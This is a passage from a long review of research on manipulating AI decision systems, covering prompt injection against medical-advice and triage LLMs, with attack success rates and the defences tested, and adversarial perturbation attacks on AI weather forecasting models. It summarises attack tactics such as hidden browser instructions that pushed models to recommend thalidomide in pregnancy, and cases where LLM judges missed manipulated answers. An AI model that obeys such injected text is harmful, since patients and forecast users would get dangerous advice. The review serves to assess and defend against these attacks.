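GPT-4o's rewrites were not designed to mislead the other models, so deliberate manipulation could have a larger effect. A patient who could resubmit a message and see each result could look for the wording that worked best, much as the black-box attacks described earlier do with numbers.

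### How much people vary

*The MedPerturb Dataset*, an earlier study by the same group (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared four LLMs with 36 medical students on 800 texts. The students recommended managing at home much more often than the models did. The students' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was only 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they reached a unanimous answer about 14% less often than the models.

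The study concluded that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the people. It compared them using mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the rewrite. This is a weak basis for the comparison, because a model or person who gives nearly every patient the same answer cannot score highly. A model that recommended managing at home for 2% of patients and never changed its answer after a rewrite would score 0.14 bits. A student who recommended it for 40% of patients and changed one answer in five, equally often in each direction, would score 0.26 bits and appear more stable. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended tests, so this limit applied to them. The accuracy measure in the later study avoids this problem.

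When GPT-4 rewrote a case as a conversation or a summary, the students recommended fewer tests and more care at home, while the models' recommendations barely changed. AI-written summaries could therefore alter nurses' triage decisions even in a hospital where no model assigns triage levels.

### Background details and opening words

Patients also mention facts about their lives that have little to do with their illness. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested whether such facts change the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level that GPT-4o-mini assigns. Zhang wrote a favourable and an unfavourable sentence on each of 32 topics, such as insurance, housing and means of transport, and added them one at a time to the start of emergency records from a Boston hospital. For about three-quarters of the topics, the two versions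 produced significantly different average levels. For some topics, both versions moved the level in the same direction, so just mentioning the topic had an effect.

A triage nurse could reasonably consider some of these details, such as a recent discharge from hospital or fear of a violent partner. Others, such as private insurance, should make no difference. The model also treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage level, so the model could favour White patients without any mention of race. The study covers one small model, but it identifies an easy form of manipulation, since a patient can add such a sentence and staff have little reason to check it.

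The order of the facts matters too. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, progressively longer portions of conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked them to assign an ESI level at each stage. LLMs generated 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and clinicians wrote the other 50.

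When the models received the complete record at once, their agreement with the correct triage level was between 0.59 and 0.70 (weighted kappa). In the conversations, agreement was lower and reached a plateau after the first four turns, in which the patient explains the reason for the visit. Deleting those four turns changed agreement by 0.02 to 0.21 at that point, and the effect persisted through the rest of the conversation. Deleting later turns made almost no difference. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six, even though the models could identify warning signs in the later turns when asked.

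Three clinicians read 50 of the generated conversations and chose when to commit to a level. They usually waited longer than the models did, and their agreement with the correct level was at least 0.88, compared with 0.295 for the best model. The gap might be smaller at a real triage desk, where clues may be less tidy than in conversations generated from a record with a known level. The main tests ran without extended reasoning, but turning it on did not remove the plateau.

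This pattern gives a patient's opening words unusual influence. A patient who first reports chest pain may keep a rating based on it even after describing a pulled muscle, and a serious symptom may not raise the rating if it is mentioned after a minor complaint. Srirag and colleagues deleted and reordered turns but did not test misleading openings, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### The threshold inside a triage model

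Rewording a case changes the triage decision only if it moves the case across the model's threshold. An LLM that replies "go to the emergency department" has no visible threshold, but its behaviour implies one. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows how to infer it.

Let *p* be the probability that a patient needs emergency care. Let *C*ₘ be the cost of missing an emergency and *C*ᵤ the cost of an unnecessary visit. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of *pC*ₘ, and sending the patient to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*ᵤ. Hospital is the cheaper choice when

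*p* > *C*ᵤ / (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₘ) = 1 / (1 + *r*),

where *r* = *C*ₘ/*C*ᵤ is the cost ratio. A model with a ratio of 10 treats a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and sends anyone whose probability is above 9%. At a ratio of 5 the threshold is 17%, at 1 it is 50%, and at 0.1 it is 91%.

The researchers asked each model for the probability in one query and for a triage recommendation in another, using 1,248 variants of written cases. They then calculated the ratio that best explained the recommendations. The ratios varied widely across 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, although all the models put more weight on missed emergencies than on unnecessary visits. A hospital that changes its model, or only the reasoning setting, may therefore change its triage threshold without knowing it.

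The cost ratio determines which patients are vulnerable to a change of wording. In log-odds, a case's margin is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + ln *r*,

and the model recommends hospital when this is positive. Suppose a patient's honest message leads to an estimate of 18% and the ratio is 5. The margin is 0.09, so the patient goes to hospital. If a more hesitant tone lowers the estimate to 15%, the margin becomes −0.13 and the patient stays at home. With a ratio of 10, the patient would go to hospital either way.

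Text can also change the ratio itself. Yamin and colleagues told the models in ordinary language how much worse one error was than the other, using ratios from 0.01 to 100. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed these instructions closely. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not as far, and the smallest models without reasoning hardly adjusted. In the example above, lowering the ratio from 5 to 4 would keep the patient with an 18% estimate at home without changing any medical facts. The researchers gave the instruction as the system's operator would, and did not test it inside a patient's message or a retrieved document, where it would be a prompt injection.

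Yamin and colleagues also offer an explanation for the poor results of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026. In an earlier test, the service had recognised only 48% of emergencies and had sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The researchers found that GPT-5-mini, the model the service reportedly used, could rank cases by urgency very well. When they told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught was roughly 50% higher, with no increase in unnecessary visits. A badly chosen threshold for sending patients to hospital therefore seems to explain much of the failure, but not all of it, because the service also caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary visits. The evidence is also narrow, since the 64 emergencies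 in the earlier test were variants of only four cases.

### Prompt injection in medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between a patient and an LLM across 12 scenarios, including a pregnant woman with nausea and a patient with a severe cough. Half of the conversations contained an injection meant to make the model recommend an unsuitable treatment, and the rest served as controls. Some injections adapted to the patient's situation and presented the treatment as a sensible choice, while others supplied invented research or guidelines in its favour. The researchers added the injection at the third of six turns and checked the recommendation at the fourth.

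The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while the models gave unsafe recommendations in only four of the 108 controls. It succeeded in every conversation with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. Two turns later, 75 of the 108 conversations still contained the manipulated advice. In 45 of the 108 conversations, the attacker only wanted the model to recommend red ginseng, and all of those attacks succeeded. Without them, the success rate is 90%.

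Those were small, cheap models, so in October 2025 the researchers tried three of the strongest then available. They simulated malicious code in the user's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message. The instructions were meant to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack worked in five of five attempts on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the controls produced the recommendation. The results show that the stronger models were also vulnerable, but five attempts per model are too few to establish a precise rate, since even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of about 50%.

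Triage might be easier to attack than treatment advice. An attacker who wants a model to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman has to overcome a well-known medical prohibition, while changing a patient from level 2 to level 3 may be enough to delay care and would look unremarkable to most readers. However, the success rate of attacks on drug advice can't show whether triage is in fact easier to attack.

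### Injection in emergency cases

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) comes closer to triage. Its benchmark contains 644 cases with the attack in the user's own message, and 600 of these are in the emergency triage category. The tactics include demanding an immediate answer, claiming medical authority and saying that the safety rules are switched off. Another 582 cases hide the attack in a retrieved document, for example as a false guideline update, but none of those is in the triage category.

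The benchmark scores the harm in a model's answer from 0 to 4 and counts 3 or more as serious. Across 13 models without added defences, 64% to 99% of attacks in the user's message produced seriously harmful answers, as did 2% to 64% of attacks in retrieved documents. In a smaller check in July 2026, attacks in the message produced seriously harmful answers 63% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 70% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while attacks in retrieved documents produced none with either model. Neither model is among the newest today.

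The absolute rates are unreliable because they depend on which LLM does the scoring. Lee, Jang and Choi's main judge rated 60% of one model's valid answers as seriously harmful, while a smaller judge from the same family rated none of them that way. The main judge also failed to return a usable score for 27% of all answers to attacks, and the headline figures count those answers as harmful. Two physicians agreed closely with each other about which answers were dangerous, but this does not show that the judge agreed with them.

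The cases also differ from those at a triage desk. The researchers built the direct attacks from medical exam questions, and one published example is a question about the best next step in treating a man with signs of poisoning. An experiment that measured how often an injection changes a patient's assigned Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level would be more useful to a hospital.

### Instructions, priorities and filters

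The most direct defense against prompt injection is to separate instructions from data, so that the model follows only the developer's instructions and treats all other text as data. Another defense is to filter the text before it reaches the model. Lee, Jang and Choi tested simple versions of both. The table gives the rate of serious harm, averaged over the 13 models they tested.

| Defence | Attack in user's message | Attack in retrieved document |
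|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 28.0% |
| Tell the model to put the developer's instructions first | 80.0% | 26.9% |
| Use a small LLM to clean the user's message | 69.3% | 26.2% |
| Use a small LLM to clean retrieved documents | 79.9% | 25.2% |
| Clean both, adjusting the strength to the threat | 73.5% | 24.3% |

Telling the model which instructions to prioritise made no difference on average to the success of attacks in the message. Filtering the message helped somewhat, but in some cases the filter removed the description of the patient and left the attacker's instruction, and a model that had answered safely without the filter then gave a harmful answer. Stronger defences also made some models refuse harmless questions more often. With both filters, Meditron-70B refused 34% of harmless questions, up from 16%. The researchers describe these filters as diagnostic tools rather than products,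 so a hospital could reasonably expect filters developed as products to work better.

Training can make the separation stronger than an instruction alone can. *SecPO* (2026) describes a method that trains models on examples of injection. In one of its test cases, an attacker hid a request for a plausible but wrong diagnosis in the description of a software tool. The model trained with this method still gave the correct diagnosis, haemorrhoids, while a model trained with an earlier method followed the request and diagnosed inflammation of the rectum. The paper presents this case as an illustration, and a single case cannot establish a success rate.

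### Limiting what an injection can reach

Developers can also redesign the software around the model. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) rebuilt an application that writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19. The original version gave one LLM all the data and tools, and assembled its input partly in the user's browser. The new version divided the work among several LLM agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and assembled the input on the server. Kearns tested both versions with five models and synthetic patient records.

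In the original version, users who altered the data passing between browser and server succeeded in 59% of attacks. The new version ignores such alterations, so these attacks no longer work. The change would not stop the browser attack simulated by Lee, Jun and colleagues, because the malicious code in that attack alters the patient's own message, which the server has to accept.

For text in record fields and retrieved records, the result depended on what the attacker wanted.

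| Attacker's aim | Success, original version | Success, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a record field | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved record | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Obtain data, misuse tools or replace the report | 21.7% | 2.5% |

The redesign stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the software act outside its job. It had little effect on attempts to change the diagnosis through a record field, although that result comes from only 30 trials per version. An agent without access to other patients' files cannot disclose them, whatever its instructions, but it must still read the current patient's record to reach a diagnosis, so altered text in that record can still affect the result.

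Triage has the same difficulty, because a patient who types "I can't breathe" should change the model's output. The system therefore has to let the patient's text influence the triage level, and can only try to block text that influences it in the wrong way. Kearns describes a stricter design, CaMeL, which plans the steps of a task from the trusted request alone so that retrieved text cannot add or change a step. But it too mainly protects actions and data, while a triage level is a conclusion drawn from text that the hospital does not control.

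### Detecting a manipulated answer

Kearns's new version included a filter that compared incoming text with 55 known injection phrases, looked for suspicious keywords and measured how unusual the text was. The filter rejected no legitimate requests but stopped only two of the 20 record-field attacks. Hauke and colleagues cite earlier work in which input filters caught 60–80% of attempts. A filter that looks for commands will miss an injection written as an ordinary clinical remark and does not protect against a misleading tone.

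Checking only the model's answer works badly when the attack removes information. Hauke and colleagues hid instructions in hospital discharge letters that made Gemma-3-27B leave serious conditions out of its summaries. An LLM judge that saw only the answers flagged two of 50 manipulated summaries. Physicians who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none, since a reassuring summary looks normal to someone who hasn't seen the letter. If an attack made a triage model leave out a symptom such as chest pain, the omission could escape notice in the same way.

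The researchers then used a second model to translate Gemma's internal activity into plain language. From these descriptions, the judge flagged 49 of the 50 manipulated cases and only one of 50 clean ones. The method also worked for omissions in Llama-3.3-70B. It did worse against a different attack, which steered the model towards a particular drug. The most effective text version of that attack produced the drug in all 50 answers, but the judge flagged only seven from the internal descriptions and none from the answers. The attacks were not designed to evade the method. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial model through the internet usually doesn't have.

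### Fixed levels and a check on vital signs

Software can force an LLM to return only one of five triage levels. This stops an injection from adding dangerous advice or disclosing a record, but the injection can still change the level, which is what somebody trying to jump the queue wants. In Kearns's experiment, the new version blocked every attempt to replace the report with other text, but most attempts to change the diagnosis through a record field still worked.

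A system that records only the triage level can also lose useful advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined cases that models had placed one level below an emergency, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For one patient with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, the models' written answers were more cautious than that level. They advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not test.

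Asking the model to rate its confidence in the triage level does not solve the problem. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a nurse would have caught none of those errors.

Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital can ask the model only for a probability and compare it with a fixed threshold outside the model. Injected text could still distort the probability, but text about priorities could no longer change the cost ratio the hospital had chosen. The hospital would have to set the threshold using cases its own clinicians had reviewed, because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

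A rule-based check on vital signs adds evidence that wording cannot change. Ordinary software reads the heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, assigns a level by fixed cut-offs, and combines it with the model's level:

final level = min(model's level, rule's level),

where 1 is the most urgent. If an injection persuades the model to give level 4 to a patient with a heart rate of 130, and the rule gives level 2, the patient stays at level 2. The software has to apply the rule after the model has answered. Kearns's new version gave its agents the output of a separate X-ray classifier, but an LLM still wrote the report, and injections could still change the diagnosis.

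The rule protects only patients whose vital signs are abnormal. A person with early signs of a stroke or thoughts of suicide may have a normal pulse and oxygen level, so the rule would not correct an urgency level that altered text had lowered. It also doesn't prevent exaggeration from raising a patient's urgency, because it always keeps the more urgent of the two levels. Keeping the less urgent level would stop some patients from jumping the queue, but it would also downgrade every real emergency with normal readings. The readings have to come straight from the monitor, because if an LLM copies them out of a note, injected text could change the numbers that the rule checks.

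## Altering weather observations to create or hide a warning

Weather warnings, like checks on vital signs, depend on genuine measurements, but these come from a vast number of instruments that belong to many countries. Someone who altered a few of the measurements could try to create a false warning or hide a real one. Since 2025, several studies have found that small changes to the input can reverse an AI model's forecast. None demonstrated this through the whole system, from a real instrument to a published warning.

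### From measurements to a trigger

A global forecasting model represents the atmosphere as values such as temperature, wind and pressure at each point on a grid. A grid with points one degree apart has 65,160 points and more than five million values. Satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft rarely take measurements exactly at those points, so weather centres have to merge the measurements into the grid, a process called *data assimilation*.

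Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, describe it as a balance between two errors. The merged value should be close to the new measurements, but also close to a short forecast made from the previous grid, known as the background. In the simplest case, with one temperature at one point, the merged value *x* minimises

(*x* − *g*)² / *σ*₁² + (*x* − *y*)² / *σ*₂²,

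where *g* is the background forecast, *y* is the measurement, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their typical errors. Suppose the background is 18 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 °C reads 22 °C. The merged value is 18.8 °C, because the less reliable number gets less weight. If nine more thermometers of the same quality read 18 °C, the merged value falls to 18.3 °C. One false reading therefore has less effect when there are many honest ones nearby.

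The forecasting model starts from the merged grid. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the air will move, which takes a supercomputer. AI models learn from decades of past weather and can produce a global forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer. Centres usually run a model many times to get a range of possible outcomes, called an ensemble.

A weather service or aid agency then compares the forecast with a trigger. Some agencies release money before a disaster, so that families can move livestock or buy food while the roads are still open. A typical rule pays out if

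(forecasts that predict at least *R* mm of rain) ÷ (all forecasts) ≥ *q*.

Suppose an agency runs 50 forecasts and pays out if at least half predict at least 200 mm of rain. If 23 do, an attacker has to raise only two more to 200 mm to trigger the payment. A false payment could leave the fund empty when a real flood comes. Lowering the forecasts could delay the money until after a flood. Most of the attacks below attempted the harder task of turning a forecast of ordinary weather into one of an extreme event, or the reverse.

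### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, a Google model that they considered the best available in April 2025. They assumed an attacker who wants to fabricate or hide extreme weather at a chosen place and time, and who can slightly change the merged grid. They also assumed that the attacker has white-box access, which is realistic because Google has published the model.

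GenCast forecasts from the two latest grids, *X*ₜ and *X*ₜ₋₁. The attacker looks for perturbations *δ*ₜ and *δ*ₜ₋₁ that minimise

*A*(*f*(*X*ₜ + *δ*ₜ, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *δ*ₜ₋₁)),

where *f* is the forecast and *A* is a score that gets lower as the forecast approaches what the attacker wants. To predict a storm over London, for example, *A* can be minus the lowest wind speed forecast anywhere in the London area. For each weather variable, the changes must average zero across the grid, and their standard deviation must not exceed *ε*. The attacker therefore can't warm the whole planet slightly, and has to hide the changes within the ordinary noise of the data.

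The usual gradient methods struggle against GenCast. For each 12-hour step, the model starts with random noise and gradually removes it over 40 passes through a large neural network. A two-day forecast has four steps, so an attacker would have to trace the gradient back through 160 passes, which takes too much computation. The starting noise also changes from one forecast to the next, so a perturbation tuned to one start may not work with another.

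Earlier attacks on this kind of model replaced all the rounds with a single one at a randomly chosen noise level. Imgrund and colleagues use two, one from the noisier half of the process and one from the cleaner half, which reduces 160 passes to eight. They improve the perturbation 50 times and draw fresh noise each time, so it has to work for many random starts. After each improvement, they bring the changes to each variable back within the limit:

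Π(*δ*) = (*δ* − mean of *δ*) × min(*ε*, *s*) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes. The second round matters a lot. In a test on 200 targets, going back to a single round reduced the attack's effect by 28% for temperature, 41% for wind and 66% for rain.

### Invented storms and a hidden hurricane

The researchers randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 largest population centres and a date in 2022 for each. They altered the grids from two days earlier and measured how much noise it took, on average, to push the forecast past a threshold for extreme weather. The table also gives the average effect of the largest perturbation they allowed, which increased the noise by 0.25%.

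| Forecast | Extra noise needed for an extreme event | Effect of 0.25% extra noise | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

The attack can change every value in the grid. In the paper's summary, this appears as a change to less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentage is the increase in overall noise. The squares of independent errors add up, so if the background's typical error is 1, an increase of 0.08% requires changes with a typical size of √(1.0008² − 1), or about 0.04. An increase of 0.25% requires about 0.07. If the background temperature is typically wrong by 1 °C, the attack typically changes temperatures by 0.04 to 0.07 °C, which is still small for a forecast that ends up 25 °C too warm.

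Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real disasters, using grids from two and a half days before each one peaked. GenCast had correctly predicted heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan, which hit India and Bangladesh in 2020. After the attack, the predicted storm dropped its rain over the sea and faded before reaching land, which looked plausible. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the researchers lowered the predicted wind at the real landfall site and raised it at another, and the forecast track moved away from New Orleans. The attack on the European heat wave of 2006 was less convincing, because the altered forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer. These three chosen cases show that hiding a disaster is possible in the model, but not how often it would work.

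The low detection rates were measured with a statistical test that checks whether the grid is noisier than it should be. The test assumes that the normal amount of noise is constant and exactly known, which makes detection unrealistically easy for the defender. Two older attacks needed so much noise that the test caught at least 95% of their attempts in five of six comparisons.

However, the test has other limits that favour the attacker. It measures only the total amount of noise, but the attack depends on the noise's pattern. The rates also apply to the smallest perturbation that produced an extreme event, not to the larger ones that added 25 °C or 221 mm. The paper does not report how many false alarms the test would raise. The results show that one simple test fails, but they do not establish the paper's broader conclusion that statistical detection is not viable.

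### Attacks on other forecasting models

Three other studies from 2025 attacked different models, and each tried to make the changes hard to notice in its own way. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, shape the changes in place and time. Their method splits the data into broad patterns and fine details. In the simplest case, it replaces two neighbouring values *a* and *b* with

(*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2.

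The attack mostly changes the differences between neighboring values rather than their sums. For example, if it raises one temperature by 0.3 °C and lowers the next by 0.3 °C, the regional average stays the same. It does this across time, latitude and longitude at once.

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts the attack to one variable, or to one variable in one region, and penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) attacks a chain of two programs. GraphCast, another Google model, forecasts the weather, and separate software finds the tropical cyclones in the forecast and draws their tracks. The tracking software gives no gradient, so the researchers attack a substitute neural network.

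| Study | Model attacked | Limit on changes | Attacker's target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng, Galib and colleagues | CLCRN and FourCastNet | 2.5 standard deviations for any value | A different temperature, rainfall or amount of sunlight at one place | Close for temperature, poor for rain |
| Arif and colleagues | FourCastNet | Penalties, but no fixed limit | A 24-hour forecast that shows the weather expected after five days | Forecast moved towards the target |
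| Deng, Santos and colleagues | GraphCast and a cyclone tracker | 3 standard deviations for any value | A different cyclone track | 65% of target tracks matched |

These limits are far looser than in the GenCast attack. In the global temperature data used for FABLE, one standard deviation is 21 °C, so the rules allowed a change of more than 50 °C at a single point, though the average change was roughly 0.2 °C. FABLE also trades accuracy for changes that are harder to detect. On the same data, an older attack came nearly five times closer to the attacker's target forecast but changed the input more than twice as much.

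FABLE failed to produce the rainfall forecasts it targeted. Its error at the target location was 69.4, compared with 69.0 for an attack that tried random noise and kept the best result. The most accurate method still had an error of 63.0. In the GenCast study, however, rain was the easiest forecast to change. One possible reason is that FABLE's targets were specific amounts, some as high as the heaviest rain in the dataset, while the GenCast attack only had to push the forecast above a threshold. A trigger for aid also only requires the forecast to exceed a threshold.

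Arif and colleagues report that their changes were smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The temperature attack was 0.565 times the overall size of that noise, and the attack limited to South America was 0.105 times. But the noise affected all 20 weather variables across the whole map, while each attack changed only one variable, and the South American attack changed it in only about 6% of the map. By the paper's formula, the two attacks typically shifted the altered temperatures by 0.76 and 0.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 for the noise. If a standard deviation is about 21 °C, as in FABLE's data, those shifts are 12 to 16 °C, which a forecaster could hardly miss. The South American attack also failed to reproduce the intended temperature pattern, perhaps because the model mixes in air from outside the region.

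The cyclone study is the most relevant to emergency decisions, since evacuation plans depend on a storm's predicted track. In tests on ten major storms, with forecasts of nine and a half days, its attack matched 65% of the target tracks. A forecast counted as a match if at least half the points on its track were within two degrees of the target, or roughly 220 km, so some matches could still point to a different stretch of coast from the target. For Hurricane Zeta, the attack matched targets that were on average 180 and 240 km from the original track, but not those 480 or 755 km away. It could still remove the storm from the forecast, which might do more harm than moving it.

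The same study also tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in each weather variable. Set to flag the most unusual 5% of normal inputs, it caught 30% of the attacks, or 80% after the researchers showed it examples of the attack. At the strictest setting, which flags only 1% of normal inputs, it caught none, with or without the examples. The 80% result shows that an attack's pattern can reveal it, though these changes were much larger than GenCast's and the test covered only ten storms.

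### From the grid back to the instruments

Imgrund and colleagues changed the merged grid, but an attacker in practice could change only the measurements that go into it. They argue that one compromised satellite would be enough. Satellites supply about 90% of the data, and a satellite in polar orbit passes over every point on Earth about twice a day. About 100 satellites contribute, so the average one should account for more than 1% of the measurement error, whereas the researchers limited their attack to a 0.25% increase in noise.

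The thermometer example gives a rough estimate for a single reading. With ten thermometers, each has about 7% of the weight in the merged value, so an attacker would have to change one reading by about 1 °C to move that value by 0.07 °C. That is 14 times the change in the grid, but only half the thermometer's typical error, so the paper's assumption about size is reasonable.

Producing the right pattern is harder. The attack requires particular changes in wind, temperature and pressure at many heights, but satellites mostly measure radiation, from which a weather centre infers those values. Data assimilation then blends the false readings with the background and with genuine readings from other satellites. The study did not test whether any false readings would produce the required pattern after this process. It predicts that the problem will get easier for attackers, because newer AI systems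 go directly from measurements to a forecast, and an attacker with such a model could compute the gradient for each reading.

An attacker without full knowledge of the model, who could only watch its forecasts, would need at least 1,000 attempts, which would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could instead develop the changes on a published model, but only if they also worked on the secret one. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) adjusted 732 starting grids to make GraphCast's forecasts more accurate. The adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62% four days ahead, but reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, by only 21%. Although that experiment aimed to improve forecasts, an attack would probably also have less effect on a model it wasn't designed for.

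Forecasts change as new data arrive, so an attacker who hid a hurricane on Monday would have to keep hiding it on the following days, or the warning would come back. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that earlier changes could make this easier, since each new grid is partly based on the last one and would carry some of them forward.

### Quality control and the Paris thermometer

Weather centres check measurements before merging them and reject readings that jump implausibly over time, disagree with nearby instruments or differ too much from the background. In the thermometer example, the expected difference between reading and background is √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 °C. A rule that rejected differences more than three times this size would accept a reading up to 6.7 °C from the background, so a change of 1 °C would not by itself trigger the rule. These checks are meant to catch broken instruments,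 and a carefully planned attack could pass them.

Cruder tampering is easier to spot. In April 2026, the temperature sensor at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport recorded two sudden evening spikes. During the second, the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The betting website Polymarket used only this sensor to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris, and one trader made more than $21,000. The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and complained to the police about tampering.

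*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) mentions speculation about a battery-powered hairdryer but reports no confirmed cause. The authorities opened an investigation on 4 May, according to CommentCaMarche's *C'est terminé pour Polymarket* (2026).

Independent meteorologists and bettors noticed the spikes. One of the meteorologists, Ruben Hallali, runs a company that certifies data for parametric insurance, which pays out automatically when a measurement reaches a set level. Hallali was already monitoring that station for clients. An aid trigger based on a single rain or river gauge has the same weakness as the bets, because there are no other readings to offset a false one. An attacker needs neither an AI model nor a gradient to exploit this weakness, and a gauge in a remote district may have no independent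 expert monitoring it.

### Physics-based models and human forecasters

A physics-based forecast from the same data might expose an attack on an AI model. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, give some reasons to expect this. They study whether small interventions in the real atmosphere could prevent extreme rain, and use the GenCast attack as a comparison. They ran the attack on all 219 events in 2022 that met their definition of extreme rain, changing only temperature and wind. It cut the predicted rain by 95% on average, which confirms that GenCast is easy to manipulate.

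But the altered forecasts made little physical sense. In some cases, rain vanished from the target area without increasing nearby. The biggest changes were high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. When the researchers gave the altered grids to GraphCast, predicted rainfall decreased in examples from India and Brazil, but not by enough in one from Japan. They did not try a physics-based model, but note that changes that upset the balance between wind, pressure and temperature may quickly die out in such a model.

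An attacker could make the changes more realistic. Ueyama and colleagues' own method adjusts the forecast while GenCast is still removing the noise, which keeps the result closer to real weather. At a high setting, it reduced the rain by 85% with much less disturbance elsewhere, and its changes carried over to GraphCast better than the original attack's did. The method can't be used as an attack in its current form, because it alters a predicted grid 12 hours ahead instead of today's measurements. But it suggests that defenders shouldn't count on future attacks looking unrealistic.

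Imgrund and colleagues considered using a physics-based model to check the AI model whenever it predicts extreme weather. They object that this would miss a hidden storm, because a forecast of calm weather would never prompt a check. Running both models every time would solve that problem. Their stronger objection is that AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones, so a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. A forecaster who saw a hurricane in one forecast and calm seas in the other would still know to look more closely, but the disagreement wouldn't affect an automatic trigger that used only the AI forecast.

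Human forecasters would probably question a 5 °C heat wave. They might accept a cyclone that fades at sea, as Amphan did in the altered forecast, especially if the change appeared gradually over several updates. None of these studies reports showing altered forecasts to forecasters, so there is no measurement of how often people catch them.

### Whether to delay AI forecasts

Imgrund and colleagues conclude that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources, because the other defenses all fall short. Their test for detecting manipulated observations failed, and nobody yet has a forecasting model with certified robustness. Adversarial training would probably require too much computation or make forecasts worse. Using only trusted instruments would mean giving up useful data, and an attacker could still compromise one of those instruments.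 The likely attacker would be a state, which may already operate its own weather satellites.

The argument is strongest against replacing physics-based models altogether. It is weaker against running AI models beside them, since the study did not show that an attack would survive data assimilation or distort the forecasts of both kinds of model. Delaying the use of AI models could also do harm, which the study does not examine in detail. If AI models predict cyclones earlier, delay would certainly deprive some people of an extra day to evacuate, whereas an attack is only a possibility.

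Weather services already use AI models for forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model, AIFS, into regular operation in February 2025, shortly before the GenCast study appeared. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a group of AI models, including one built on GraphCast. Both introduced the new models alongside their physics-based ones, so forecasters can compare the two.

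It is less clear how many aid triggers depend on AI forecasts in 2026. Aid agencies often get their forecasts from weather services or flood centres, so an agency may rely on an AI model without having chosen one. The attack studies did not test any agency's trigger. An agency can assess its exposure by checking which model produces the forecast behind its trigger, whether the trigger also requires a matching forecast from a second model, and whether a person reviews the result before the money is released.

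## Making the model itself harder to fool

Most triage and aid systems rely on one model, so they have no second forecast to compare with the first when an input is wrong. Developers have tried to make such models resist manipulation by training them on manipulated examples, proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a decision, or screening out suspicious inputs. Training on manipulated examples has worked best in experiments on tabular data. Proofs are more dependable but cover only small changes, and screening has often failed once the attacker knew about it.

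### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters *θ* that give a low average loss on honest records. Adversarial training looks for parameters that still give a low loss after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ],

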